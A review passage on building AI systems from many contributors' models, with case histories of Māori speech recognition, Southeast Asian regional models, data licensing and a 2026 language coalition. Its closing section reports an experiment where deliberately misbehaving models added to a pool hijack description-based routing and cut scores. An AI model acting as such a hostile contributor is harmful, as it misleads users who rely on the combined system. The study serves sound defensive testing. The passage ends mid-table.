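Feng's group tried an early version of community models in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). The researchers fine-tuned six copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. These models wrote comments on a question, and a general model such as ChatGPT used the comments in one of three ways. It could summarise them all, pick the one that best fitted a value or group named by the user, or answer once for each comment. In the third case, the software combined the answers as

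*d* = *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

where *d*ᵢ is the set of probabilities that the general model gives after reading community model *i*'s comment, and *w*ᵢ is the community's share of the population. This suits a picture of what a whole country thinks. It suits the widow less well, because a community with 1% of the weight can change the probability of an answer by at most one percentage point.

The third mode brought answers about 15% closer to the results of national surveys, on a standard measure of distance. The improvement was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), probably because the news and social media were mostly American. With one version of Llama 2, instructing the model to reflect diverse views produced answers closer to Nigerians' than the whole system did.

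The researchers then added a model for Asian culture or one for African culture. The Asian model reduced the distance by a further 5.2% for Japan and India, and the African model reduced it by a further 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. Results for other groups stayed about the same. An organiser can therefore fill a gap without retraining the general model. But each "community" was a continent, and the researchers trained its model on an existing collection of texts about culture, so no Nigerian or Kenyan community decided what the African model should learn.

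Adding a community's model also didn't ensure that its comments reached the user. When the general model summarised the comments, its final answer reflected only about 51% of them on average.

An independent test was less favourable. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the same community models on questions about health, such as refusing a vaccination or donating a kidney, and measured how many of the relevant values each answer covered. With all eight general models that had been through preference or instruction training, simply asking for diverse views covered more values than using the community models did (32.2% against 18.1% for ChatGPT). The community system did relatively better at matching the spread of opinion in a population. It was at a disadvantage because its models had learned from texts about politics and culture, not health, but a real community's model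 would also get questions its makers hadn't prepared for.

### Separately trained parts of one model

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for organisations that want to help train a shared model without handing over their data. The organiser first trains a model on public text and publishes it. Each data owner downloads it and copies its feed-forward blocks, the components in each layer that process one token at a time. The owner trains only the copies, alongside the original blocks, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Because every owner trains with the same public model, the copies from different owners also learn to work together.

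Each owner also produces a list of numbers, *r*ᵢ, that represents the kind of text its part is good at. To combine the parts, the organiser puts these lists together to form a router. For each token, the router compares *r*ᵢ with the model's current representation of the text, *x*, and gives the part a score. The best-scoring parts, four out of eight in the full version, process the token, and the layer's output is

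*y* = sum over the chosen parts of *p*ᵢ*M*ᵢ(*x*)

where *M*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of part *i* and *p*ᵢ is its share, calculated from the scores. An owner can leave at any time, because the organiser only has to delete that owner's part and list. When Shi and colleagues removed the part trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks.

They compared this design with simpler ways to combine a public model and three specialist models, one each for mathematics, code and educational text. The table gives average scores on 24 tasks.

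| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Averaging weights equally | 39.6 |
| Routing each question to one model | 40.0 to 40.8 |
| Averaging next-word probabilities, with more weight for the models that best predict the question's text | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training on all the data, same computation | 46.3 |
| Joint training on all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

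Keeping the data apart therefore lowered scores by a few points compared with the best joint training, but did not lower them when computation was equal. The specialists often performed poorly on their own. The one trained on code averaged 27.5, well below the public model, because it had lost general skills. A community's own fine-tuned model could have the same problem, and keeping the public model alongside it helps.

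Contributors still need a lot of computing power and text. The public model trained on a trillion tokens, which took 512 Nvidia H100 chips three days. Each specialist then trained on 50 billion tokens, 5% as many, which would take a single chip at least 77 days. A Javanese group would struggle to gather that much text, since very little of the web is in Javanese. A smaller specialist might need less, but Shi and colleagues didn't test a contributor with far less text.

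Training text can sometimes be recovered from a model even when contributors don't share the data itself. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether they would reproduce the rest. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from the combined model, 1.6% from the mathematics specialist alone, and 0.1% from a model that wasn't trained on them. They recommend extra privacy protection for sensitive data, and a collection of family letters would probably need it.

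Shi and colleagues acted as all the data owners themselves, using datasets such as news, Reddit posts and academic papers in place of closed data. The experiment therefore tested the technique but not whether real data owners would take part.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, extended the design to later stages of training, including training to follow instructions. Adding parts for mathematics, code, software tool use and safety to a finished model raised its average score from 31.3 to 49.1, close to the 50.5 from retraining on everything at once. Simply averaging the weights of the specialist models scored 36.9 when they had changed little, and 6.5 when extra training had moved them far apart.

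The combined model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, while complete retraining kept it at 43.2. This loss would matter to the widow, but it is not visible in the average. Morrison and colleagues also found that contributors could no longer keep the shared layers fixed during these stages. Their system averages the different versions of those layers, so each contributor influences a part that everyone uses, and removing a contributor completely would require recalculating the average.

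### Combining 61 researchers' models

The participation study used models that different people had actually built. From October 2025 to February 2026, Feng and colleagues approached 236 researchers and obtained 61 models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They ranked the models on general tests and built combined systems from the top 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

Merging requires models of the same design, so the researchers trained a separate copy of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to imitate each contributed model's answers to 12,325 practice questions. They then merged these copies instead of the original models.

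The study tested the combined systems on 15 tasks in five areas. It compared them mainly with open-weights models from 2024, the median training year of the contributed models. One of these competitors, Llama 3.1 405B, has 2.38 times as many parameters as the 32 contributed models together. Combined systems outperformed the competitors by up to 15.42% on average (95% confidence interval 10.09% to 21.13%), which is the study's main result. The table gives the best result in each area.

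| Area | Best competitor | Best combined system | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 78.5% | 81.3% | 3.5% |
| Reasoning | 75.7% | 79.7% | 5.2% |
| Knowledge | 34.8% | 37.0% | 6.3% |
| Safety | 56.6% | 69.0% | 21.9% |
| Following instructions (reward score) | 8.36 | 12.22 | 46.2% |

The percentages in the last column average 16.6%, slightly more than the study's own figure. Much of that average comes from the 46% gain in following instructions, without which the average is about 9%. A reward model scored this area, and the percentage gain in its scores isn't meaningful, because adding 10 to every score would cut the gain to 21% without changing any answers. The combined system probably does follow instructions better, since newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI chose its answers in nearly all comparisons.

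Extra computation or fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the other gains. Feng and colleagues let Llama revise its answers or reason for longer, until it used as much computation as any of the three leading methods. They also fine-tuned it on 10,751 practice questions. The best combined systems still did better.

The three leading methods all train the contributed models further. Model Swarms, which had the best average rank, treats each model's weights as a position in space and repeatedly moves the models towards positions that score well on practice questions. It ends with one set of weights, so the most successful way to use many contributors' models in this study produced a single model, which costs little to run. Unless that model receives information about the user, it is also a uniform model, and the theory about pooled preferences applies to it. A contributor's skill may disappear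 if no practice question calls for it, so whoever chooses the questions has much of the power over which skills the model keeps.

Routing often got worse as the pool of models grew, because the right model became harder to find and questions could go to malicious or duplicate models instead. Another method, comparing the models' confidence in their finished answers, avoided this decline. But with 32 models available, it used only 6 to 21 on any task, and a single model supplied between 47% and 98% of the answers. A model contributed to such a system by a Javanese group could therefore almost never be used to answer a question.

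### Whether differences between contributors helped

The combined systems did well on two tests related to human diversity. In one of them, Value Kaleidoscope, a system reads a description of a situation and judges whether a value, such as a duty to protect others, supports or opposes it. Model Swarms scored 77.3%, compared with 56.3% for Llama 3.1 405B, the best large competitor. Always giving the most common answer would score 50.5%. Model Swarms searches for weights that do well on practice questions, which may account for part of the gap. A language model wrote the values in the test, so a high score means agreement with that model's list, not with the people in the situation.

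CulturalBench tests knowledge of everyday customs in different countries. The best combined system scored 68.6%, a modest gain over the 64.8% scored by the best large model, DeepSeek's 236-billion-parameter model from 2024. The test groups customs by country, so a system could do well on Indonesia without knowing how a Javanese speaker should address an uncle.

A larger pool adds both computation and variety, so Feng and colleagues ran another test in which every system had eight models. They changed how varied those models were and averaged the results across four methods of combining them.

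| Change in the pool of eight | Gain |
|---|---|
| From eight copies of one model to eight different models | 14.5% |
| From one university to eight institutions | 18.0% |
| From eight American models to two American and six from elsewhere | 18.8% |
| From the pool with the most similar answers to the one with the most varied | 3.8% |

This is the study's best evidence that variety helps, though model quality may explain some of the gain from more institutions. The researchers picked the highest-ranked models that met each condition, so a pool limited to one university has to include lower-ranked models. This objection applies less to the country test, because most contributors worked in the United States. But the table doesn't show that other countries' values or languages caused the gain, since most models specialised in skills such as mathematics, document search or tool use.

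The gain was smallest when variety was measured most directly, by how much the models' answers differed. Average disagreement in that test ranged only from 51% to 59% across pools, so a wider range might have had a larger effect.

Feng and colleagues also report that combined systems solved more than 15% of the problems that none of the 32 models had solved alone. They give three examples, all logic puzzles with five options. Random guessing would solve 20% of such puzzles, so if most of the problems were like these, the result is weak evidence of a new ability.

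The researchers also removed models one at a time to measure how much each contributed to a combined system, and found no consistent relationship between a model's own score and its contribution (the correlation was always below 0.18). This gives organisers a reason to accept models that do badly on general tests. Yet the researchers had used general scores to choose the 32 models. They left out models including GlossLM, which labels the grammar of sentences in many languages, and one that classifies attitudes towards homelessness in social media posts. Neither is a general chatbot, so leaving them out was reasonable, but the same kind of selection could exclude a community's specialised model.

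### Who took part

All 61 models came from academic research. To take part, contributors filled in a form and agreed to the use of a model they had already released. Feng and colleagues present this low effort as an advantage, and suggest that the more than 2.9 million models on Hugging Face could be added in the same way. Contributing is easy for people who can train a model, but the widow can't, and Feng and colleagues leave tools for people like her to future work.

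Contributors had decided what their own models should learn, which gave them more influence than most raters have. The researchers made the remaining decisions, including which models to keep, how to combine them and what to test. They acknowledge that they assembled and ran the systems centrally and did not implement collective governance.

To find out whether contributors benefited, the researchers invited them to compare their own model's answers with the combined system's on the problems they had built their model for. Four accepted, each from a different area, and the combined system won most of the comparisons. Thirty paid raters then judged 75 pairs of answers without knowing which source had produced each answer. They preferred the combined system in 70.8% of 2,250 judgements and the contributor's model in 10.9%, and called the rest ties.

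This comparison shows that a researcher with one small, specialised model could get better answers from the combined system. The raters never saw answers from a leading chatbot, so the comparison can't establish whether the combined system is better than one. The raters varied in age and ethnicity, but all had English as their primary language, so their ratings are little evidence of how well the system serves people who write in other languages.

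### Newer models and other ways to collaborate

The main comparison models were two years old when the study appeared, so Feng and colleagues added four open-weights models from 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. The best combined systems still outperformed all four on five of the 15 tasks. Those five covered exam questions, factual recall, declining requests when appropriate, and requests from real chats. The newer models led on mathematics and other demanding reasoning. The study used closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as judges but did not include them in this comparison.

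Feng and colleagues expect that systems combining contributed models would stay close to the leading systems if they used newer contributions. That is plausible, but removing the models that contributors trained in 2025 made reasoning worse and hardly affected other areas. A combined system's reasoning therefore depends on getting recent models, and most contributors start from a company's model. In this pool, 47 of the 61 models were adaptations of Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.1.

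Other groups' experiments suggest that mixing different models is often unnecessary. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had one model write a final answer from six drafts. The final answer beat a reference answer 59.1% of the time when the drafts came from six different models, and 65.7% of the time when all six came from the best single model. In more than 200 further experiments, both the quality and the variety of the drafts helped, but quality mattered more, so a mixture can do worse than a single model when its weaker models lower the average quality.

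Li and colleagues also tested specialist models in general knowledge, code and mathematics. Repeated drafts from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures on each subject. Specialists are still useful, because the organiser needs the right one for each task. The best single model for a letter in *krama* might be the Javanese group's, and adding drafts from models that can't write in that register could make it worse.

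*When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that picking one model's finished answer beat blending several answers in all 42 tasks, and that the blended answers lost to a single model more than 80% of the time. This fits the participation study's finding that exchanging text between models often cost far more than running Llama without doing better overall. The result is less relevant to methods such as Model Swarms, which change the models' weights instead of blending their answers.

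People can also collaborate on a single model from the start, the alternative that Feng and colleagues rejected in their position paper. According to the participation study, contributors to Marin, an open project, provide data and computing power to a joint training process that produces one model. They have to adapt to a shared way of working, and their contributions are hard to separate afterwards. But someone who has text and no model might be able to help Marin, whereas the participation study accepted only finished models.

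There is little evidence on which approach performs better. Combined systems built from four companies' base models beat Marin's 32-billion-parameter base model on nine of 15 tasks. These systems had received extra training that Marin's model had not, so Feng and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

### Variety and control

A company could get much of the benefit of varied models on its own by training or downloading 32 specialist models and merging them by the same method. The tests in these studies would not distinguish its system from one that communities had built. Community participation might still produce kinds of variety that a company wouldn't think of, such as knowledge of when a nephew may stop using *krama*, but researchers would have to test for that separately.

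In a small early test, Feng and colleagues combined four models, one from a less research-intensive university, one from a non-profit institute and two designed for many languages. On six tasks, some of them about languages and cultures, the combined systems generally did better than the best single model. The researchers did not compare this pool with a similar one from better-represented contributors, so the gain may have nothing to do with who made the models. To separate the effect of combining models from the effect of who made them, they would need pools that match in size, quality and subject and differ only in who decided how the models were built. The people the models are meant to serve would then have to judge the answers.

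Feng and colleagues argue that contributors keep some power because they can refuse to join, set conditions or withdraw their model. That power depends on how much the organiser needs the model. Removing the news part from FlexOlmo hardly affected other tasks, which makes it easier for an owner to leave. But a Javanese group could also withdraw its model from such a system without most other users noticing, so threatening to leave would give the group little influence over how the organiser runs the system.

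## Case histories of models built by and for underserved communities

In most experiments on combined models, researchers stood in for the communities that such systems are supposed to serve. But some communities and a few governments have built their own language technology. We can learn from their histories whether such projects are possible, what they cost and who made the decisions, but not what would have happened otherwise. A company might have improved its own model anyway, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for Yoruba. Projects that collapse early are also seldom well documented.

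Small groups have built specialised tools, such as speech recognisers, and kept control of them. Efforts to build general-purpose models have been less successful. Regional developers mostly adapt large companies' models, and the developers who matched a leading model soon fell behind again.

### Te Hiku Media's Māori speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs collectively to five Māori tribes. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) recounts how elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions at a meeting in 2013 that led the station into digital technology. The aim was to pass on the Māori spoken in their region. The station's archive held thousands of hours of audio, and in 2017 staff began to transcribe interviews with elders. The work was so slow that they decided to build a speech recogniser,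 a program that turns speech into text.

To train a Māori speech recogniser, Te Hiku needed recordings with matching text, so it asked the public to read phrases aloud. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and supplied over 300 hours of speech. The first recogniser learned from about 400 hours and got 27% of words wrong. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, by Te Hiku employees Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), reports that by 2024 Te Hiku had 5,000 hours of training data and an error rate of 10%. The recogniser has 120 million parameters, compared with 1.55 billion for OpenAI's Whisper, which covers dozens of languages.

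New Zealand's government paid for much of this. Te Hiku won a grant in 2018 and a larger one in 2019, worth NZ$13 million according to Scoop. The larger grant runs for seven years from 2020, according to *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), published by the public broadcaster RNZ. Te Hiku will therefore soon have to renew or replace the grant. RNZ plans to use Te Hiku's tools to make its recordings easier to find. Researchers at the University of Auckland are also developing a pronunciation tool with Te Hiku.

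One update that Te Hiku held back is the best evidence that community control changed the product. Engineers had trained a new version of the speech recogniser to handle conversations better, because the old one often lost the text when a second person began to speak. The new version made fewer errors overall, but Te Hiku's language specialists noticed that it was worse at the Far North dialect, in which native speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*. When a speaker said *whakamua* ("forward") this way, the recogniser sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

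The team would not release it because they cared more about representing their community correctly than about the average error rate. They suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the fault, since English speakers normally spell an *h* sound with a plain *h*. They added about 90 hours of Māori with many regional accents and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages. This fixed the fault, and the error rate fell further. The same update also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence, but the specialists were willing to release a version with that fault because the result was still grammatical.

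Engineers at a large company might well have released the update, since the average score had improved. But a company could also hire Far North speakers and let them block a release. The episode is a good argument for giving speakers that power, but a weaker one for having them build the whole model.

### Projects with fewer resources

Te Hiku had an archive, a paid staff and state money, which most speakers of small languages lack. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, began in 2019 with volunteers. In 2020 its members reported building translation tests for more than 30 African languages, with help from people who had no formal training in the field. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) names Masakhane and Te Hiku as examples of communities that develop technology for themselves. Masakhane is best known for data and tests that anyone can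 use, including large companies, so its work may account for part of the rise in those companies' scores.

Even a very small community can organise this kind of work. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Contributors translate English sentences into Hula and record speech, and elders lead the review. Community members started the project, designed the platform and govern the data. They intend the collection as a basis for translation and speech tools, but the project has not yet shown that it will lead to a useful model.

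### Singapore's SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes the SEA-LION models for the languages of Southeast Asia. In 2023 the Singaporean government announced S$70 million for a national language-model programme that included this work. AI Singapore chooses the languages and the training data, and it publishes the weights. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat adapted the models in 2024 for Sahabat-AI, which covers Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese.

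AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION from scratch, then switched to adapting companies' models. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen among the starting points of later versions. The September 2026 release, which AI Singapore describes in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), starts from Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

Adapting a model is cheap compared with building one. For the larger of the two new models, AI Singapore ran 32 Nvidia H200 chips for 187 hours to train the base model further on regional languages, reasoning and code. That is about 6,000 chip-hours, or $18,000 if a chip rents for $3 an hour, excluding additional training, data and salaries. On AI Singapore's own tests, SEA-HELM, the larger model scored 63.44, compared with 49.30 for the Nvidia model it was adapted from. The smaller model's score rose from 46.06 to 51.57.

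AI Singapore also kept Nvidia's Nemotron tokenizer, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into roughly five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did. Text in these languages therefore takes longer to process, and the model learns less from the same amount of training. Replacing the tokenizer would require changes to other parts of the model. AI Singapore also trained the new models without any dedicated Filipino text, although its tests include the language.

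### BLOOM and Sailor 2

BLOOM was the most ambitious attempt to build a large multilingual model collectively. Hugging Face began organising BigScience, the project that built it, in 2021. More than a thousand researchers joined, and French public bodies gave them about €3 million worth of supercomputer time. Any three participants fluent in a language could add it to the model if they agreed to select its sources and guide the processing of its text.

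BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022, with 176 billion parameters and coverage of 46 languages, though not Javanese. Participation got a language included but couldn't make up for a lack of text. Yoruba, for example, made up only 0.006% of the training data. Meta released its first Llama models in early 2023. The largest had about a third as many parameters as BLOOM but was trained on almost four times as much text, and developers soon preferred Llama. BigScience was a temporary project, so it had no permanent team to keep BLOOM competitive.

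Sailor 2, another model for Southeast Asia, also fell behind quickly. Sea AI Lab, the research arm of a Singaporean internet company, led its development, starting from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In early 2025, the developers reported that the 20-billion-parameter version won about half of its comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o in the region's languages. By October 2026, it was well behind the leading models and did worse than SEA-LION on every task in a large regional test.

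### Regional and general models on the same tasks

That test comes from *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), for which professionals translated existing tests into 12 Southeast Asian languages. The table gives average scores in the eight languages, including Javanese, that the researchers class as low-resource.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Reading questions | Summaries | Translation errors (lower is better) |
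|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.4 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 36.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 | 34.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 29.7 | 6.1 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.2 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 27.5 | 8.6 |
| Sailor 2 20B | 77.6 | 34.3 | 46.1 | 27.2 | 12.6 |

The leading general models scored highest on every task, by wide margins in mathematics and science. SEA-LION v4 27B, an adaptation of Google's Gemma 3 27B, differed from it by less than a point on each task. Nearly all of SEA-LION's ability on this test therefore seems to come from Gemma. Han and colleagues conclude that regional training remains a vital strategy, but such similar scores are weak support for that.

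Most of the researchers who made this comparison work for Google, whose model ranked first. The closed models are probably much larger than SEA-LION, which a university could run on its own computers. The tasks are mostly translations from English and Indonesian school science, so they measure little of what a regional developer might know better, such as how to address an uncle in Javanese. The comparison also leaves out SEA-LION v4.8, whose 14-point gain on SEA-HELM suggests that regional training can help more when the base model is weaker in those languages. But AI Singapore designed SEA-HELM, just as Google's researchers designed the other test.

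Regional models sometimes outperform even recent general models, as in Stanford HAI's example of an Arabic model that outscored GPT-5.1. But they may not keep up for long. Sailor 2 matched GPT-4o, by its developers' account, when GPT-4o was already several months old, and less than two years later it was far behind Gemini. A regional developer with a fixed grant has to keep adapting new base models to stay competitive.

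For Māori speech recognition, it's harder to say who is ahead. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said in 2024 that its tools were the best in the world, with 92% accuracy. ElevenLabs, which sells speech recognition, reports that its Scribe model got 15.6% of Māori words wrong on FLEURS, a public test, compared with 36.5% for Whisper and 42.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2. Te Hiku's 10% error rate comes from a different test, so we can't rank it against these figures.

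Te Hiku built its own test because its staff considered FLEURS unfit for Māori. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, reports that only four people read the Māori sentences in FLEURS, two of them with poor pronunciation. It also reports that the sentences are translations of Wikipedia articles, with grammatical mistakes typical of learners. To describe heavy traffic, for instance, the translator used *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. Te Hiku's test instead uses natural speech from 37 people, including interviews and community meetings.

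As Te Hiku's recogniser improved on the speech of elders, it got worse on the FLEURS benchmark. So a company could lead on FLEURS and still fail the people Te Hiku most wants to serve. But Te Hiku keeps its own test private to protect the community's control over it, so outsiders can't check its claim to have the best recogniser. Te Hiku and the companies could settle this by letting an organisation they both trust run all the recognisers on both tests.

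Large companies have also begun to work with Māori institutions. Jones complained in 2024 that no proficient speakers had helped create global companies' tools. In July 2026, Google and the Māori language commission announced more accurate pronunciation of place names in Google Maps (Tukaki, 2026, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*). Pressure from projects like Te Hiku may have encouraged this, but Google might have done it anyway.

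### Why some communities keep their data closed

Te Hiku doesn't release its recordings openly. It wrote its own licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship. Under it, Te Hiku looks after the data without owning it, follows Māori custom in deciding who may use it, and returns any benefit to the people the data came from.

An open licence gives everyone the same right to use data, but profiting from it takes engineers and computers, which large companies have and most Indigenous groups lack. A company could train on free Māori recordings and then sell a speech service back to Māori. Te Hiku argues in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* that opening its data would allow Māori to be "colonised digitally". In November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig similarly warned that a community loses the value of its data when it keeps giving that data to outsiders who "don't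 care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

*Power to the People?* (2022) reports that some Māori believe Māori themselves should carry out any project that uses their data, and should benefit from it directly. This goes beyond consent or payment, and would rule out most partnerships in which a company trains the model, however generous the terms.

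Restricted sharing can work between partners who trust each other. RNZ agreed to let Te Hiku train its tools on archived broadcasts, the first time RNZ had opened its archive for AI development. After consulting Māori, RNZ and the national sound archive set conditions. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings, and Te Hiku may use only material that RNZ has already broadcast, and only for purposes covered by the agreement. The partners will also review whether the tools handle dialects and old names better.

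A licence, however, restrains only developers who have to ask for the data. The Japan Times (2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web, more than three times the amount used to train Te Hiku's first speech recogniser. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) points to firmer protection in Colombia, where it says the law recognises Indigenous communities' rights over their language data. Enforcing such a law still depends on someone finding out what data a foreign company used.

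Closed data also has a drawback for the community. Many Māori speakers use the assistant that came with their phone, and it may stay worse at Māori if its developer can't use the best recordings. Te Hiku built its recognisers with free software from Mozilla and Nvidia. This is consistent with its policy, which objects to unequal power to profit, but it shows how much small projects gain from other people's openness. A possible compromise, for communities that can afford the chips, is to train part of a shared model separately, as in FlexOlmo.

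### Consent and payment through the Mozilla Data Collective

Communities that want to share data on their own terms can use the Mozilla Data Collective, which Mozilla launched in November 2025. Owners can offer a dataset to everyone, limit who may download it and for what purpose, or charge for it. An owner can be one person, a cooperative or a trust. The platform's safeguards include watermarks, identity checks for people who download data, and consent screens designed to slow users down.

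The dataset's owner receives the whole fee, and the buyer pays the platform another 5%, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). If a Javanese cooperative charged $10,000 for a collection of letters in *krama*, the buyer would pay $10,500. Paid datasets became available on 30 July 2026, according to Pangeanic, a commercial data company that was among the first sellers. The platform is thus open to companies as well as communities.

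Payment goes to whoever uploads the data, who may not have written or recorded it. In a cooperative with 2,500 contributors, a $10,000 sale comes to $4 each, so the money would probably be better spent on something they share. A company that has trained a model on the letters can keep using what the model learned after the cooperative changes its mind, unless the original licence forbids this and someone can enforce it.

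Fees may also discourage the companies that communities want to attract. A firm that already expects little profit from Javanese has even less reason to improve its model's Javanese if it must pay for the text. A community might therefore give its data free to non-profit developers and small local firms, and charge only large companies. The platform allows this distinction, which a standard open licence generally does not.

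Governments are also collecting language data. Togo has asked its citizens for texts, recordings and translations to develop models for the country's languages, according to *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026). Such a scheme can reach more people than a volunteer project, but speakers gain control only if the government gives them a say in how it uses their contributions.

### The coalition of September 2026

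On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations announced a joint effort to let an estimated 3.4 billion people use AI in their own language and voice within five years. *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (Gates Foundation, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane, AI Singapore, the Mozilla Data Collective and ElevenLabs among the signatories, but not Te Hiku Media.

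The partners plan to build shared language data under open licences, measure progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty. Working together makes sense because communities know their languages, large companies have the computers and already reach hundreds of millions of users, and foundations can pay for work that would never earn a profit. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that Google is already funding the collection of more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India, 30 times as much as Te Hiku had in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic acknowledged that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

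The partners have not decided who will control the work and have given themselves a year to settle the coalition's governance. Meanwhile, a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, and the Gates Foundation may press partners to fill the larger gaps. The founding statement calls for local ownership and for communities to lead, but gives them no vote or veto.

The coalition's aims of open data and data sovereignty may conflict. An open licence lets anyone use a dataset, so the community that supplied it can't exclude a company it distrusts, and data sovereignty often means having that right. The Gates Foundation limits the call for openness to "non-proprietary" data, which could leave room for restricted collections like Te Hiku's. The effect of that limit depends largely on who decides which collections are proprietary. If the funders decide, a community that needs their money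 may find it hard to refuse an open licence.

Control of the benchmarks matters just as much. The partners want model makers to use shared tests, but FLEURS shows that a test in a hundred languages can contain mistakes a fluent speaker would catch at once. Speakers could choose the material and reject bad questions, but they would need pay and authority. The coalition also needs a passing score for models, because people can "use" one that writes clumsy Hula. Whoever sets that score will largely determine whether the coalition reaches 3.4 billion people.

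The statement is vaguest about who will benefit from the finished models. It says that value should flow back to participating communities but doesn't promise them a share of revenue, cheaper access or the weights of any model trained on their data. A company could meet the commitments by improving a closed model that it alone controls. This might still be a large improvement for many users, such as the widow in Central Java, but it would do little for people who object to depending on that company.

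### Who speaks for a community

Projects run by a community can also neglect some of its members. Te Hiku's staff consider the most important part of their test to be the recordings of four native speakers born before 1930. Te Hiku accepted a new version that handled these voices better but did slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on speech that mixes Māori with English. Te Hiku and the tribes that own it want to restore the speech of the elders, but Duncan and colleagues expect younger speakers and learners to use this technology most.

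Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours the Far North dialect. Its bilingual part has ten men and three women, because the recordings come from gatherings where men do most of the speaking. Using natural speech made the test more realistic, but it also made it reflect the community's rules about who speaks in public.

Speakers of a dialect can build their own tool if it takes few enough resources. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) describes a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori that master's student Kingsley Eng made with his supervisor, Te Taka Keegan. According to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), it needed less than eight hours of good recordings, while developers usually expect to need hundreds. The voice can run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection. This is one of the clearer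 cases for having many developers, because speakers of one dialect did not have to persuade speakers of another to change a shared model.

Some minorities can't so easily build their own models. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reports that the board for the country's sign language wants more Deaf people, especially Deaf Māori, to help develop sign-language technology. The board's chair, Catherine Greenwood, warned that misrepresented signs could do serious harm in hospitals and courts. Deaf Māori belong to two minorities, so a project led by hearing Māori or by Deaf people of European descent could miss what they need.

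Regional models have the same problem on a larger scale. When AI Singapore trained SEA-LION v4.8, it gave the greatest weight to examples in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese. Javanese has more native speakers than several of these, but it appeared mainly in sentence pairs with English, which had at most a fifth of that weight. A model for Southeast Asia can therefore give Javanese speakers low priority, much as a global model does.

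A model run by Javanese speakers would again face the question of whose speech counts as correct. The standard for *krama*, or polite speech, comes from the old court cities of Yogyakarta and Surakarta, and experts from there might mark another district's version as wrong. *Vavanagi* proposes five levels of community involvement, from consultation to full governance. Even a project at the highest level could leave every decision to a few respected elders, so its organisers would still need to consult the people whose speech the elders correct.

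## Tests and reports of harm from open contribution

A system that accepts models from many independent groups can draw on their knowledge, but it can also admit faulty, one-sided or hostile models. The harm these do depends heavily on how the system combines its models. A bad contributor can easily take over a system that picks one model for each question. Blending many models makes takeover harder, but it tends to override a lone model that is right. A single company's model has its own versions of these problems, some of them worse.

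### Malicious models

In their participation study, Feng and colleagues took six of their highest-ranked models and added two that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The table gives scores before and after the addition; a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Questions that tempt people into misconceptions | Declining requests when appropriate | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by written descriptions of the models | 0.652 → 0.190 | 0.470 → 0.129 | 0.858 → 0.457 |
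| Models revising their answers after reading the others' | 0.660 → 0.632 | 0.277 → 0.285 | 0.830 → 0.823 |
| Ranking all the answers and fusing the best | 0.653 → 0.650 | 0.295 → 0.305 | 0.890 → 0.892 |

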